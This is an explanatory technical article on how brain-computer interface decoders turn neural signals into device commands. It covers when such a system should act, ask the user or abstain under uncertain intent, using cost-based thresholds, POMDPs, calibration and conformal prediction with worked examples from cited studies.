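# What AI Decoding of Brain Signals Should Do When the User's Intent Is Ambiguous

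## How a decoder turns brain signals into actions, and why intent can be unclear

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device. Its main users are people who think clearly but can no longer move or speak well, for instance because of a brainstem stroke, a spinal cord injury, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. With a BCI, some of them can move a cursor, steer a wheelchair, close a robotic hand, or talk through a synthetic voice. The system records voltages, and software uses them to estimate what the person wants. Often the voltages fit more than one intention. The device can then act on its best guess, ask the user, or do nothing. The right choice depends on why the intent is unclear and how much harm a mistake could do.

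### From electrodes to a moving device

Electrodes can record brain signals from the scalp, from the surface of the cortex, or from inside it. Scalp recording (electroencephalography, or EEG) needs no surgery and is fairly cheap, but the tissue between brain and scalp blurs the signal, and blinks and muscle activity easily mask it. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography, or ECoG) give a cleaner signal over a fairly wide area but cannot pick out single neurons. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a person with ALS used six speech commands to run computer applications through an ECoG implant, with a median accuracy of 90.59% over three months and no refitting of the decoder. Arrays of fine needles in the cortex record electrical spikes from individual cells and small groups of them. They give the sharpest signal but require more invasive surgery, and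 their recordings may degrade over months or years as the tissue reacts and the electrodes shift. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) review these options in *From Neurons to Conversation* and find none that is best on every count.

Software then reduces the voltages to features, the numbers that carry the useful part of the signal. These are typically the strengths of different rhythms for EEG, and the firing rates of nearby cells for needle electrodes. A model called the decoder maps the features to a probability for each possible intention, or to a continuous movement.

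*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes each step from brain signals to actions in a system used at home. The user, known as T15, is a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech movements. For each electrode, the software counts spikes and measures signal power, which yields 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. When T15 tries to speak, a neural network turns these numbers every 80 milliseconds into probabilities for the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, plus silence and a blank symbol. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sequence. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his voice before the illness can read them aloud. A second decoder uses the same electrodes to set the speed and direction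 of a cursor 100 times a second, and a third detects clicks. T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours in just under two years.

Devices differ in how much of the work they leave to the user. Under direct control, the user steers throughout. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) call this slow and mentally demanding in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. Under goal selection, the user picks a target and the machine works out the movement. For example, the EEG-operated robot in *NOIR 2.0* (2025) takes an objective such as "grasp the mug by the handle" and carries it out with its own motor skills. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) took this further in *NI-ACT*, using recordings from monkeys and a simulated arm. Their system reads a brief stretch of brain activity once, and the arm completes the grasp using camera images.

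### The signals a user can produce

Motor imagery means imagining a movement without making it. Imagining a hand movement weakens certain EEG rhythms over the part of the cortex that controls that hand. These changes appear on opposite sides of the head for the left and right hands, which makes the two a popular pair of commands. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) covers 66 studies of wheelchairs, robot arms, exoskeletons and similar devices. Systems built on imagery of the hands, feet or tongue tended to offer four commands or fewer, because more are hard to tell apart. Users also needed a good deal of training.

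Evoked responses are the brain's reactions to something the machine presents. *Asynchronous Control of P300-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Using Sample Entropy* defines one of them, the P300, as a deflection in the EEG that follows a rare and significant stimulus by about 300 milliseconds. A speller can flash letters in turn and look for the P300 that follows the letter the user is waiting for. Visual evoked potentials arise when a person looks at a flickering or changing pattern, so a screen of such patterns lets the user select an option by looking at it.

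Speech BCIs mostly use attempted speech, in which the user tries to talk as well as the body allows, even if nothing intelligible comes out. Inner speech is imagined talking, with no attempt to move. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in four people with implanted arrays and found closely related patterns of activity, which were weaker for inner speech. When three of the participants imagined sentences, a decoder working in real time got 14 to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. In the two who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26 to 54% wrong. All three still preferred inner speech, which took less physical effort.

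### What a probability of 80% contains

Suppose a person with paralysis sits next to a robot arm at a table with a cup on it. The arm has a small set of commands, like the four (grasp, release, move to, rotate) in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025). When a brain signal arrives, the decoder assigns an 80% probability to "grasp the cup" and 20% to all other intentions combined, including keeping the arm still.

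That 80% is a posterior: the probability of an intention after the system has seen the signal and allowed for what it expected beforehand. The expectation is the prior. Bayes' rule joins them:

P(intention | signal) ∝ P(signal | intention) × P(intention)

Suppose a decoder starts with even odds that the user wants to grasp a cup, and the brain signal is four times as probable if the user wants the cup as if not. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose the odds start at 2 to 1 because a camera sees the cup within reach and the user usually drinks at this hour. A signal that is only twice as probable if the user wants the cup then also gives 80%. Both results look the same on a screen, but in the second case context contributed as much as the brain signal. Language models supply similar starting odds, or priors, for words. Many neural networks combine the prior and the signal in one step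 and never show the prior separately. They learn it from how often each command occurred in their training data.

The usefulness of a posterior also depends on its calibration, which is how closely the decoder's confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated decoder gives the cup an 80% probability, the user wants the cup in eight out of ten such cases.

### Five reasons why intent is unclear

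Sometimes the person's intention is definite but the recording of it is poor. T15's system got more than 99% of words right when he repeated sentences from a screen aloud. By comparison, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported a 23.8% word error rate in 2023, in the first demonstration with a vocabulary as large as T15's. But of the 183,060 sentences T15 composed himself at home, 53.3% were entirely correct. Part of the gap arises because a single wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. His sentences averaged about eleven words, so if errors were independent, 99% word accuracy would make roughly nine in ten sentences perfect, and the 96.5% he reached when mouthing words without voice would make roughly two in three perfect. Card and colleagues list fatigue, speaking rate and topic among the other influences, and the home figure also includes months with an earlier,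 weaker decoder.

More data can resolve this kind of ambiguity when the errors are random, because they average out if the user repeats the attempt or the decoder records for longer. Averaging doesn't remove errors that every repetition shares, such as those that arise when fatigue or slow drift has shifted the signal. Correcting those requires refitting the decoder, which T15's system does continuously in the background.

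Two intentions can also produce similar signals, even in a clean recording. In *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control* (Ding, Karrenbach and colleagues, 2026), nine stroke survivors moved the fingers of a robotic hand by imagining the movement. The EEG decoder distinguished the thumb from the little finger with 84% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 61% when the index finger was added, and the decoder most often mistook the index finger for the thumb. In *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control* (Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues, 2025), 21 able-bodied users had scored almost the same, 80.56% and 60.61%, so stroke damage is not the main cause. The fingers of one hand activate small, heavily overlapping patches of cortex, and the signal blurs further on its way to the scalp.

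*Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder's confusion matrix to determine whether repeated readings can identify the user's goal. The matrix has one row for each true goal, showing how often the decoder outputs each label. If every pair of rows differs, even slightly, enough readings will identify the goal. With K goals, the chance of error after t readings is at most (K − 1)e^(−tΓ), where Γ measures how distinguishable the two most similar rows are. If two rows are identical, Γ is zero and no number of readings will separate those goals, even if the decoder is 90% accurate overall.

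Two decoders of one person's EEG each got 20 of 57 validation trials right, but the first had a Γ of 0.016 and the second 0.007. Halving the bound on error therefore takes about 43 readings with the first and 99 with the second. In a simulated reaching task, the second decoder accumulated 9.6 times as much excess distance from the target. Some of that gap reflects ordinary accuracy. On the held-out trials used in the simulation, the first decoder scored 48.3% and the second 34.7%, so their equal validation scores were partly luck. The theorem assumes independent readings and a fixed goal, and tired or wavering users break both assumptions.

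So collecting more of the same data separates similar brain signals slowly or never, and a different kind of data may work better. For the stroke survivors, adding very slow EEG rhythms (0.5 to 4 Hz) improved the three-finger decoder. If other data doesn't help, the user has to show what they meant in another way, such as by glancing at one of two buttons.

Sometimes the user wants nothing from the device. Engineers call this the no-control state, and *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* gives the examples of daydreaming and thinking about lunch. Many fast spellers work in time slots set by the machine, so a user who pauses to think produces a random letter, as *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* points out. This kind of error is a nuisance in a speller but worse in an orthosis, which would move the wearer's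 arm when they didn't want it to.

Private thought can trigger a decoder too. Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words. A speech decoder still detected numbers that rose as the trial went on.

Including idle periods in the training data can solve much of this problem. A decoder trained on only four commands must divide 100% of the probability among them, whatever the person is doing. Attempted speech also differs from inner speech along what the researchers call a "motor-intent" dimension, a shift in average activity that a decoder can learn. This difference doesn't help a BCI that decodes inner speech, because messages and private thoughts are both inner speech, so the user needs some way to mark which inner speech is meant as a message.

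Intent can also be unclear because the user has not decided yet, so there is no choice for the decoder to detect. The premotor cortex, which prepares movements, represents several possible reaches before the animal or person selects one. If the decoder assigns equal probability to reaching for a cup and reaching for a glass, that may be an accurate reading of an undecided user. Further readings help only once the user has decided.

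A change of mind is harder for the decoder to handle because the earlier evidence becomes misleading. If ten readings have favoured the cup and the user then turns to the glass, about ten equally strong readings for the glass must arrive before the evidence for each is equal. Direct control suffers less because each new signal can change the arm's path. If the system decodes the goal only once, the arm will move smoothly all the way to the wrong object. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their experiments kept the goal fixed and did not test how a user might revise it.

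Finally, a command can be clear while its purpose is not. A decoder may detect with near certainty that the user wants the arm to grasp a cup, but the user may want to drink, to clear a space for a book or to pass the cup to a visitor. Farhadi and colleagues suggest that a system could learn to predict the next step, since someone who picks up a cup will probably bring it to the mouth. Records of the user's habits improve this prediction, while more recordings of the grasp signal only raise confidence in the grasp. When the user wants to pass the cup to a visitor instead, the prediction from habit will be wrong and only the user can correct it.

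### Acting, asking and abstaining with the cup

At 80% probability, the arm can act by closing on the cup. This is the quickest response, but with a well-calibrated decoder it is wrong one time in five. The system can instead ask, by showing "Grasp the cup?" and waiting. Asking takes time and attention, and the answer usually comes through a channel that is also imperfect. T15 answers by holding his gaze on a button for between half a second and a second. The system can also abstain, taking no action on the signal either permanently or until more evidence arrives. T15's click decoder does this over very short periods, issuing a click only if "click" has been the more likely reading for a large enough share of a 70-millisecond window. He sets that share.

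The best of these responses depends on where the other 20% of the probability lies and why, not on the 80% figure alone. If the uncertainty comes from noise, two more independent readings as strong as the fourfold one above would raise the posterior past 98%, so a short wait is more useful than a question. If the 20% is on a command that the decoder can hardly distinguish from grasping, waiting helps little and asking helps a lot. If it is on "nothing", a question would interrupt someone who wasn't trying to give a command. An undecided user may need a moment without interruption. If only the purpose of the grasp is unclear, the arm can safely pick up the cup before the system asks what the user wants to do with it.

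If a decoder acts first and relies on the user to object, a wrong movement can startle or upset the user, which disturbs the signals the decoder needs for the correction, according to *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*. This matters more when the cup is full of hot tea than when it is empty.

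## When acting, asking or abstaining costs least

The same brain signal calls for different responses with the hot tea and the empty cup because a mistake with the tea is worse. Decision theory compares responses by their expected cost, which is calculated by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The device should choose the response with the lowest expected cost. Costs can be measured in seconds lost, effort, discomfort or an arbitrary score, as long as every outcome uses the same unit.

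### Chow's rule

Suppose the decoder gives "grasp the cup" a posterior of 80%. Closing the hand costs nothing if the user wanted the cup and 10 if the user wanted something else. Doing nothing costs 3, since the user must then start again. Acting costs 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 on average and abstaining costs 3.0, so the arm should act. If p is the posterior, W the cost of a wrong action and N the cost of doing nothing, acting is cheaper whenever

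(1 − p) × W < N, which is the same as p > 1 − N/W

For the cup, the threshold is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. This follows Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 in a paper on how pattern-recognition systems trade errors against rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule in the form most engineers use, which is to reject an observation if its largest posterior falls below a threshold set by how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Formal treatments such as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) often keep N below half of W, so the threshold stays above 50% and the system never acts on a guess that is more likely wrong than right.

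Some errors can be worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general rule for this case. The decoder should choose the command with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if even that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining. The command with the lowest expected loss is not always the most probable one. Suppose a robotic arm is holding a full mug, and the decoder gives "release" a probability of 55% and "keep holding" 45%. If an unwanted release has a loss of 40 and an unwanted hold has a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.45 × 40 = 18 for releasing and 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 for holding, so the arm should keep holding the mug.

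Hellman and Raviv's analysis gives an upper limit on how often a given threshold leaves the user without a response. Every signal that falls below the threshold t has more than a 1 − t chance of being decoded wrongly, so the share of rejected signals cannot exceed the error rate without rejection divided by 1 − t. If a decoder would be wrong 10% of the time when it always acted, it abstains on at most a third of signals at a 70% threshold. At a 97% threshold the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit, and the device might abstain on nearly everything.

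Chow's rule is optimal only if the posteriors are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If the decoder is right only 70% of the time when it reports 80%, the expected cost of acting on the cup is actually 3.0, no better than doing nothing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two separate reasons to abstain. The evidence may be ambiguous, which a low posterior should reveal, or the input may be unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. A decoder can assign a high posterior to a broken sensor's output, and Chow's rule will then accept it. The system therefore has to check that the decoder's confidence is accurate and that the input is familiar before it compares costs.

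### Adding a question

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a program can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Horvitz's program LookOut read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked whether to do so, or did nothing. The expected value of each response is a straight line when plotted against that probability. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking before a wanted action is worse than performing it right away. The lines therefore typically cross at two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

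LookOut's calculation has no term for a misunderstood answer. A BCI needs one, because the user's "yes" or "no" is often another noisy signal that the device has to decode. Let Q be the cost of the question and r the probability that the device reads the answer correctly. After a "yes" the arm closes on the cup, and after a "no" it does nothing. The expected cost of asking is then

Q + p(1 − r)N + (1 − p)rN + (1 − p)(1 − r)W

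The second term covers a user who wants the cup but whose "yes" the device misreads as "no". The third covers a user who doesn't want the cup and whose "no" the device reads correctly. The arm does nothing, and the user still has to produce the command they wanted. In the last term, the device misreads a "no" as "yes" and makes the mistake the question was meant to prevent.

If Q = 1 and the device reads every answer correctly, asking about the cup costs 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, compared with 2.0 for acting. If it reads 90% of answers correctly, asking costs 1 + 0.24 + 0.54 + 0.20 = 1.98, barely less than acting. At 85%, asking costs 2.17, so acting is better. The two cost the same at about 89.5%.

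A question's value is how much its answer lowers the expected cost, before counting the cost of asking. Here that value is 1.4 if the answer is read perfectly, 1.02 at 90% accuracy and 0.83 at 85%. Asking costs 1 each time, so 85% accuracy is too low to justify the question, and some decoders are less accurate than that. In *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control*, the 2026 study of nine stroke survivors, the EEG decoder distinguished imagined thumb and little-finger movements 84% of the time. If the thumb meant "yes" and the little finger "no", the expected cost of asking about the cup would be 2.21. The formula also assumes that errors in reading the answer are independent of the original uncertainty. If the tiredness that made the command unclear also makes the answer unclear, the question is worth even less.

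Asking protects against a decoder's overconfidence. If the decoder reports 80% but the true probability is 70%, the cost of acting rises from 2.0 to 3.0, while the cost of asking, with answers read at 90% accuracy, rises only from 1.98 to 2.32. A designer who doubts the decoder's percentages therefore has a reason to make the system ask more often than those percentages alone would justify.

### When mistakes cost more

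A wrong grasp costs 40 if the cup holds hot tea, and 100 if the cup is beside something the arm could knock onto the user. All other costs stay the same, and the device still reads 90% of answers correctly.

| Cost of a wrong action | Acting at 80% | Asking at 80% | Abstaining | Posteriors at which asking is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 3.0 | 50% to 80.3% |
| 40 | 8.0 | 2.58 | 3.0 | 73.4% to 96.1% |
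| 100 | 20.0 | 3.78 | 3.0 | 86.3% to 98.5% |

When a wrong action costs 40, asking is clearly best. At 100, abstaining is better than asking, because the answer isn't reliable enough to make acting much better than abstaining. A "yes" read with 90% accuracy raises the posterior from 80% to 97.3%, just above Chow's threshold of 97% for an action this risky. The answer lowers the expected cost by only 0.22, while asking adds 1. A more reliable answer would make asking better than abstaining. With perfect reading, asking has an expected cost of 1.6 however bad a mistake would be, because the system never takes a wrong action.

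The table assigns a cost of 3 to doing nothing, whatever the user wanted, which fits a user who wanted some other object. If the remaining 20% is instead the probability that the user wanted nothing, abstaining is correct in those cases and should cost nothing. Abstaining then costs 2.4 on average, compared with 2.0 for acting and 1.44 for asking in the original cup case. But a question would sometimes interrupt a person who was resting or thinking, which may be more annoying than a question during a task. Asking still costs less on average than acting if such an interruption costs less than 3.8. Horvitz's scheme allows for this by assigning a question separate values for users who want the service and users who don't.

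### Waiting for more evidence

The device can often wait a fraction of a second for another reading before it decides. Suppose the next reading is as strong as the one in the first cup example, where the signal was four times as probable if the user wanted the cup as if not. If the current probability that the user wants the cup is 80%, there is a 68% chance that the new reading will support the cup and raise that probability to 94%, and a 32% chance that it will count against the cup and lower the probability to 50%. The arm would act in the first case and abstain in the second. The expected cost is 0.68 × 0.59 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.36, so waiting is better than acting at once if the delay adds less than 0.64.

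A weak reading has no value by itself because it cannot change the decision. If the decoder is right only 55% of the time in telling the cup from the alternatives, one reading moves the posterior to 83% or 77%. Both are above the 70% threshold, so the arm would act either way. Three such readings against the cup, however, would take the posterior below 70% and change the decision, a possibility that a device leaves out if it calculates the value of only the next reading.

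The standard tool for looking further ahead is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of repeated choice in which the state that matters is hidden. For a BCI the hidden state is what the user wants. The model specifies how probable each brain signal is for each state, how the state may change, which actions are available and what they cost. After every signal, Bayes' rule updates the posterior over all the states, which this literature calls the belief, b. The lowest cost achievable from a given belief is

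V(b) = min over actions of [cost of the action now + expected V(b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the next signal. Acting and abstaining end the episode, so they have no second term. Waiting and asking cost a little now and lead to a new belief, from which the device chooses again. A policy lists the best action for every belief. Finding the exact optimum is usually impractical, and researchers use approximate methods.

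For the most dangerous cup, asking can be better than abstaining if the device can ask twice. Asking only once costs 3.78, compared with 3.0 for abstaining. But the device could ask again after a first "yes" and close the hand only after a second. If errors in the two answers are independent, this plan costs 2.99, slightly less than abstaining.

Bryan, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic co-adaptive brain–computer interfacing*, built a POMDP for an EEG system with two flickering lights. Users looked at one light for "left" and the other for "right". Every half second, the system received a new one-second stretch of EEG and could choose left, choose right or wait. The researchers give example rewards of +10 for a correct choice, −50 for a wrong one and −2 for each wait. They replayed recordings from ten people and compared the POMDP with a classifier that always used five seconds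 of data. On average, the POMDP was right 83.7% of the time after 3.8 seconds, and the classifier was right 82.9% of the time after five. Results varied widely between people. For the person with the clearest signals, the POMDP decided in 1.4 seconds with 94.4% accuracy, while the classifier made no errors. For another person, the POMDP took an average of 5.3 seconds and was 80.5% accurate, compared with 69.4% for the classifier.

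The policy required less confidence for people with noisier signals, because waiting gained them less. If the person with the noisiest signals had needed the same confidence as the person with the clearest, many decisions would have taken more than 12 seconds. But the policy got the noisiest person's choice right only 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be partly because the system had no way to give up. Under the example rewards, with each step counting 1% less than the one before, waiting forever scores −200 and tossing a coin scores −20, so the policy must eventually choose, even on poor evidence. If it could give up without penalty, it should do so whenever it had no prospect of a choice more than 83% likely to be right.

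Later work has applied the same method to other signals. Chanel, Dehais and Torre (2023), in *POMDP-BCI*, tested one decision model on public recordings from three kinds of BCI, and *MarkovType* (2024) treats typing as a POMDP. *An online user-centric brain–computer interface based on code-modulated visually evoked potentials* (Torre Tresols, Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and Dehais, 2026) compared a POMDP during live use with a conventional rule that accumulates evidence up to a threshold. Twelve healthy people chose among five flickering patterns. When they worked at their own pace, the POMDP took 1.55 seconds per selection, against 1.97 for the conventional rule, with equivalent accuracy. Mean accuracy was above 97% in every condition, so the trial shows that the method saves time when signals are clear but provides little evidence about users whose intentions are hard to decode.

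### Goals that the decoder confuses

More readings help only if they can distinguish the user's goal from the alternatives. Kim and colleagues use a confusion-matrix analysis to quantify the loss when the readings can't do this. They model a robot that always heads for the goal it currently estimates to be most probable, and measure its regret, which is the extra cost it accumulates compared with a robot given the true goal from the start. In their experiments, the cost at each step is the distance to the target.

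The Γ in the previous section is called Chernoff information. Each new reading multiplies the bound on the chance of confusing two goals by e^(−Γ), which is larger when the decoder's outputs for the two goals overlap more. Suppose a decoder distinguishes a cup from a glass, labeling each correctly 80% of the time. The factor is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, so each reading cuts the bound by a fifth, and about three readings halve it. If the decoder is right only 55% of the time, the factor is 0.995 and halving the bound takes about 138 readings. Hellman and Raviv's 1970 paper already contains this exponential law for a single pair of hypotheses. Kim and colleagues connect it to the cost of controlling a robot.

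The connection is a geometric series. When every pair of goals is distinguishable, the chance of pursuing the wrong goal shrinks by at least a constant factor per reading. Adding up those chances over an endless task gives a finite total. With K goals, the expected number of steps spent on the wrong goal is at most

(K − 1) / (e^Γ − 1)

where Γ belongs to the most similar pair. For the cup and the glass, this comes to 4 steps with the 80% decoder and about 198 with the 55% decoder, however long the task lasts. If two goals are indistinguishable, the chance of error stops falling. Whenever the user wants one of the two, the robot can do no better than guess between them. With all K goals equally likely, it is wrong at least 1/K of the time at every step, and its regret grows in proportion to the length of the task.

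In a controlled simulation, Kim and colleagues built five decoders for four goals, all exactly 50% accurate, that differed only in how their errors were distributed among the wrong goals. Regret over 600 steps rose from 22.7 to 162.6 as one pair of goals became harder to tell apart, even though accuracy stayed the same.

The evidence from real EEG is weaker. The two decoders with equal validation scores had regrets of 11.3 and 108.8, a 9.6-fold difference, but they also differed in accuracy on the held-out recordings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confusability. A fuller version of the bound, which counts every pair of goals, ranked the two correctly but gave values of 99.4 and 170.5, a ratio of only 1.7. Differences in accuracy probably explain much of the remaining gap.

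In a larger test with EEG from 46 people, the researchers used the measure to pick which of two decoders with nearly equal accuracy had higher regret. Across 417 pairs, it was right 56.2% of the time, averaged by person, which is close to chance. It reached 77% when the decoders used different kinds of sensor, such as muscle recordings, accelerometers and a data glove. Decoders of the same signal tend to make similar confusions, so accuracy already captures most of the difference between them. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding which sensor to add than for choosing between two ways of processing the same EEG.

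The theory assumes independent readings as well as a fixed goal. Brain signals a fraction of a second apart are correlated, so ten readings may carry only as much information as three independent ones. Errors should then fall more slowly than the bounds predict, which would make the bounds too optimistic, although Kim and colleagues describe them as conservative in this case.

The theory also leaves out questions, because it assumes that nothing the robot does affects the next signal. A question is useful because it does affect the next signal. Suppose the decoder has ruled out everything except the cup and the glass, and gives each a 50% probability. With the original costs, acting costs 5.0 and abstaining 3.0, and more readings of the same kind change nothing. If the device asks "Cup?" and treats a "no" as a request for the glass, a reply read with 90% accuracy lowers the cost to 1 + 0.1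 × 10 = 2.0. This works only if the answer comes through a signal that the device reads better than the original command.

### Who sets the costs

Someone has to supply the costs for these calculations. Bryan and colleagues assume that the user or the system's designer can state how bad a failure is relative to the benefit of a success. LookOut came with default costs, but users could replace them, or skip them and set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold directly still implies a judgement about costs. Under Chow's rule, for example, requiring 95% confidence means treating a wrong action as 20 times as bad as doing nothing.

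People may find such judgements hard to make, because a wrong action and a missed one often do different kinds of harm. It is not obvious how to weigh seconds of waiting against a burnt hand. Franc and colleagues analyse an alternative in which the designer sets the highest acceptable average loss among the actions the device takes, and the device then acts as often as that limit allows. They prove that the best policy is still to act when the expected loss is below a cut-off. A limit of, say, 2% errors is easier to discuss with a user than an abstract penalty for abstaining, but choosing the limit still fixes that penalty. If all errors count equally, thousands of safe cursor clicks can also offset a few dangerous grasps.

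A single confidence threshold for every command has the same fault. Setting the expected values of acting and not acting equal, as Horvitz does, gives each command a threshold of its own:

p* = U / (U + M)

U is how much worse it is to act on an unwanted command than to do nothing, and M is how much worse it is to miss a wanted command than to carry it out. For the original cup, U is 10 − 3 = 7 and M is 3, which gives the 70% threshold. For hot tea, U is 37 and the threshold rises to 92.5%. For "stop", M is larger than U. U might be 2 and M 50, so the arm should stop at any probability above about 4%. If the designer applied the cup's 70% threshold to every command, the arm would keep moving when the probability of "stop" was 60%, at an expected cost of 30, compared with 0.8 for stopping.

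A threshold as low as 4% requires the decoder's small probabilities to be accurate as well as its large ones. If the posterior for "stop" stays around 5% while the user is reaching for something and doesn't want to stop, the arm will hardly move. The small probabilities may also be more accurate for some commands than for others, which is another reason to set thresholds separately. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that distinguishes the types of error and limits the rejection rate for each class.

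The harm done by a wrong decision also changes during the day. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which should raise the threshold for acting, and that a missed action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which should lower it. A user can't be expected to re-enter estimates of these harms each time the situation changes, so a device would have to learn some of them from the user's choices and corrections.

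## Holding back when confidence is low or the user wants nothing

All these thresholds depend on the decoder's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is often wrong. A device needs a better estimate to hold back at the right moments, and it also needs to recognise when the user isn't giving a command.

### Where a decoder's confidence comes from

Most neural-network decoders compute one raw score, z, for each command. A function called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

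p(command i) = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all commands j)

With a score of 2 for "grasp" and 0 for "release", "grasp" gets 88%. The percentages always add up to 100%, but the formula doesn't ensure that the decoder is right 88% of the time when it reports 88%. Training pushes the correct command's percentage towards 100% on the training examples. A network flexible enough to fit nearly all of those examples tends to give equally extreme percentages for new signals, even though it makes more mistakes on them.

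*Uncertainty Quantification for cross-subject Motor Imagery classification* (2024) describes softmax as a crude estimate of the uncertainty that comes from noisy data. Softmax doesn't capture uncertainty in the model itself, which arises when the training data are scarce or unlike the signals the decoder now receives.

An ensemble is one way to estimate the model's own uncertainty. Engineers train several networks on the same task and average their percentages. If two networks both give "grasp" 50%, the average is 50%, and both outputs indicate that the signal is ambiguous. If one network gives "grasp" 99% and the other gives it 1%, the average is still 50%, but the networks have learned different rules, and more training data might settle which is right.

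Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, separate these cases with entropy, H, a measure of how evenly a decoder spreads its probability:

disagreement = H(average of the networks) − average of H(each network)

The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both examples. Two networks at 50% also have an entropy of 1 bit each, so their disagreement is zero. Networks at 99% and 1% have an entropy of only 0.08 bits each, so their disagreement is 0.92 bits.

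### Measuring and correcting overconfidence

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a decoder's choices into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of trials. Suppose a decoder reports about 90% confidence on 60 trials and gets 75% of them right. On another 40 trials, it reports about 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A low ECE doesn't make a decoder useful. With four equally common commands, a decoder that guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence has an ECE of about zero.

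The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the 88% for "grasp" becomes 73%. Engineers choose the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on trials held back from training. Scaling doesn't change which command scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. With only two commands, it also keeps the trials in the same order of uncertainty. After scaling, trials right at a 70% confidence threshold should be correct closer to 70% of the time.

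Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, compared neural networks with two older kinds of EEG decoder on four public datasets. One older method looks for combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs most between imagined movements. The other compares the correlations between electrodes with an average pattern for each movement. The neural networks were more accurate on three of the four datasets but were overconfident. On every dataset, one of the older methods had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between a decoder's confidence and its accuracy. The correlation method was underconfident until the researchers added temperature scaling, which cut its ECE on one dataset from 0.186 to 0.066.

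In this comparison, averaging five networks gave an ECE between 19.8% and 27.6%, worse than a single network on all four datasets. Kim, Ko and Lee found that ensembles lowered ECE, from 6.8% for a widely used single network to 2.6% for an ensemble of 32 and 2.3% for one of 64. They had temperature-scaled each member on held-out trials and varied the data each one trained on, while Suurmeijer and colleagues averaged uncorrected networks trained on identical data. Averaging therefore does not replace checking confidence against held-out trials.

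Those trials also have to resemble the signals the device will later decode. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* tested four decoders on recordings made after their training data. Their accuracy fell from 51–59% in validation to 27–46%, where chance is 25%. Temperature scaling reduced their expected calibration error by about 30%, but it was still between 0.156 and 0.287.

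### Sets of possible commands

Conformal prediction replaces the decoder's single best guess with a set of commands that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. Suppose the decoder is tested on 99 trials it did not train on. Each trial's score is 1 minus the probability the decoder gave to the correct command, so a trial on which the correct command got 90% scores 0.1. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.7, the set for a new signal includes every command with a probability of at least 30%. A signal decoded as 80% "grasp" and 20% "release" then gives a set containing only "grasp", while a signal decoded as 55% and 45% gives a set containing both.

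*ConformalHDC* (2026), which applies the method to neural decoding, states that the set contains the right command with a probability of at least 90% if the new trial is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that it could equally well have been any of them. When no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 90% + 1/(99 + 1), or 91%. The guarantee holds even if the decoder's own percentages are inaccurate, but a bad decoder produces larger sets.

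The decoder can act when the set contains one option, and wait or ask when it contains more. *MyoGestic* (2024) used set size when decoding hand movements from the remaining muscle signals of people with spinal cord injuries. It treated a set of one as certain. For larger sets, it chose the movement that appeared most often in the last 75 sets. This step ran on recordings after the experiments, so it did not control anything live.

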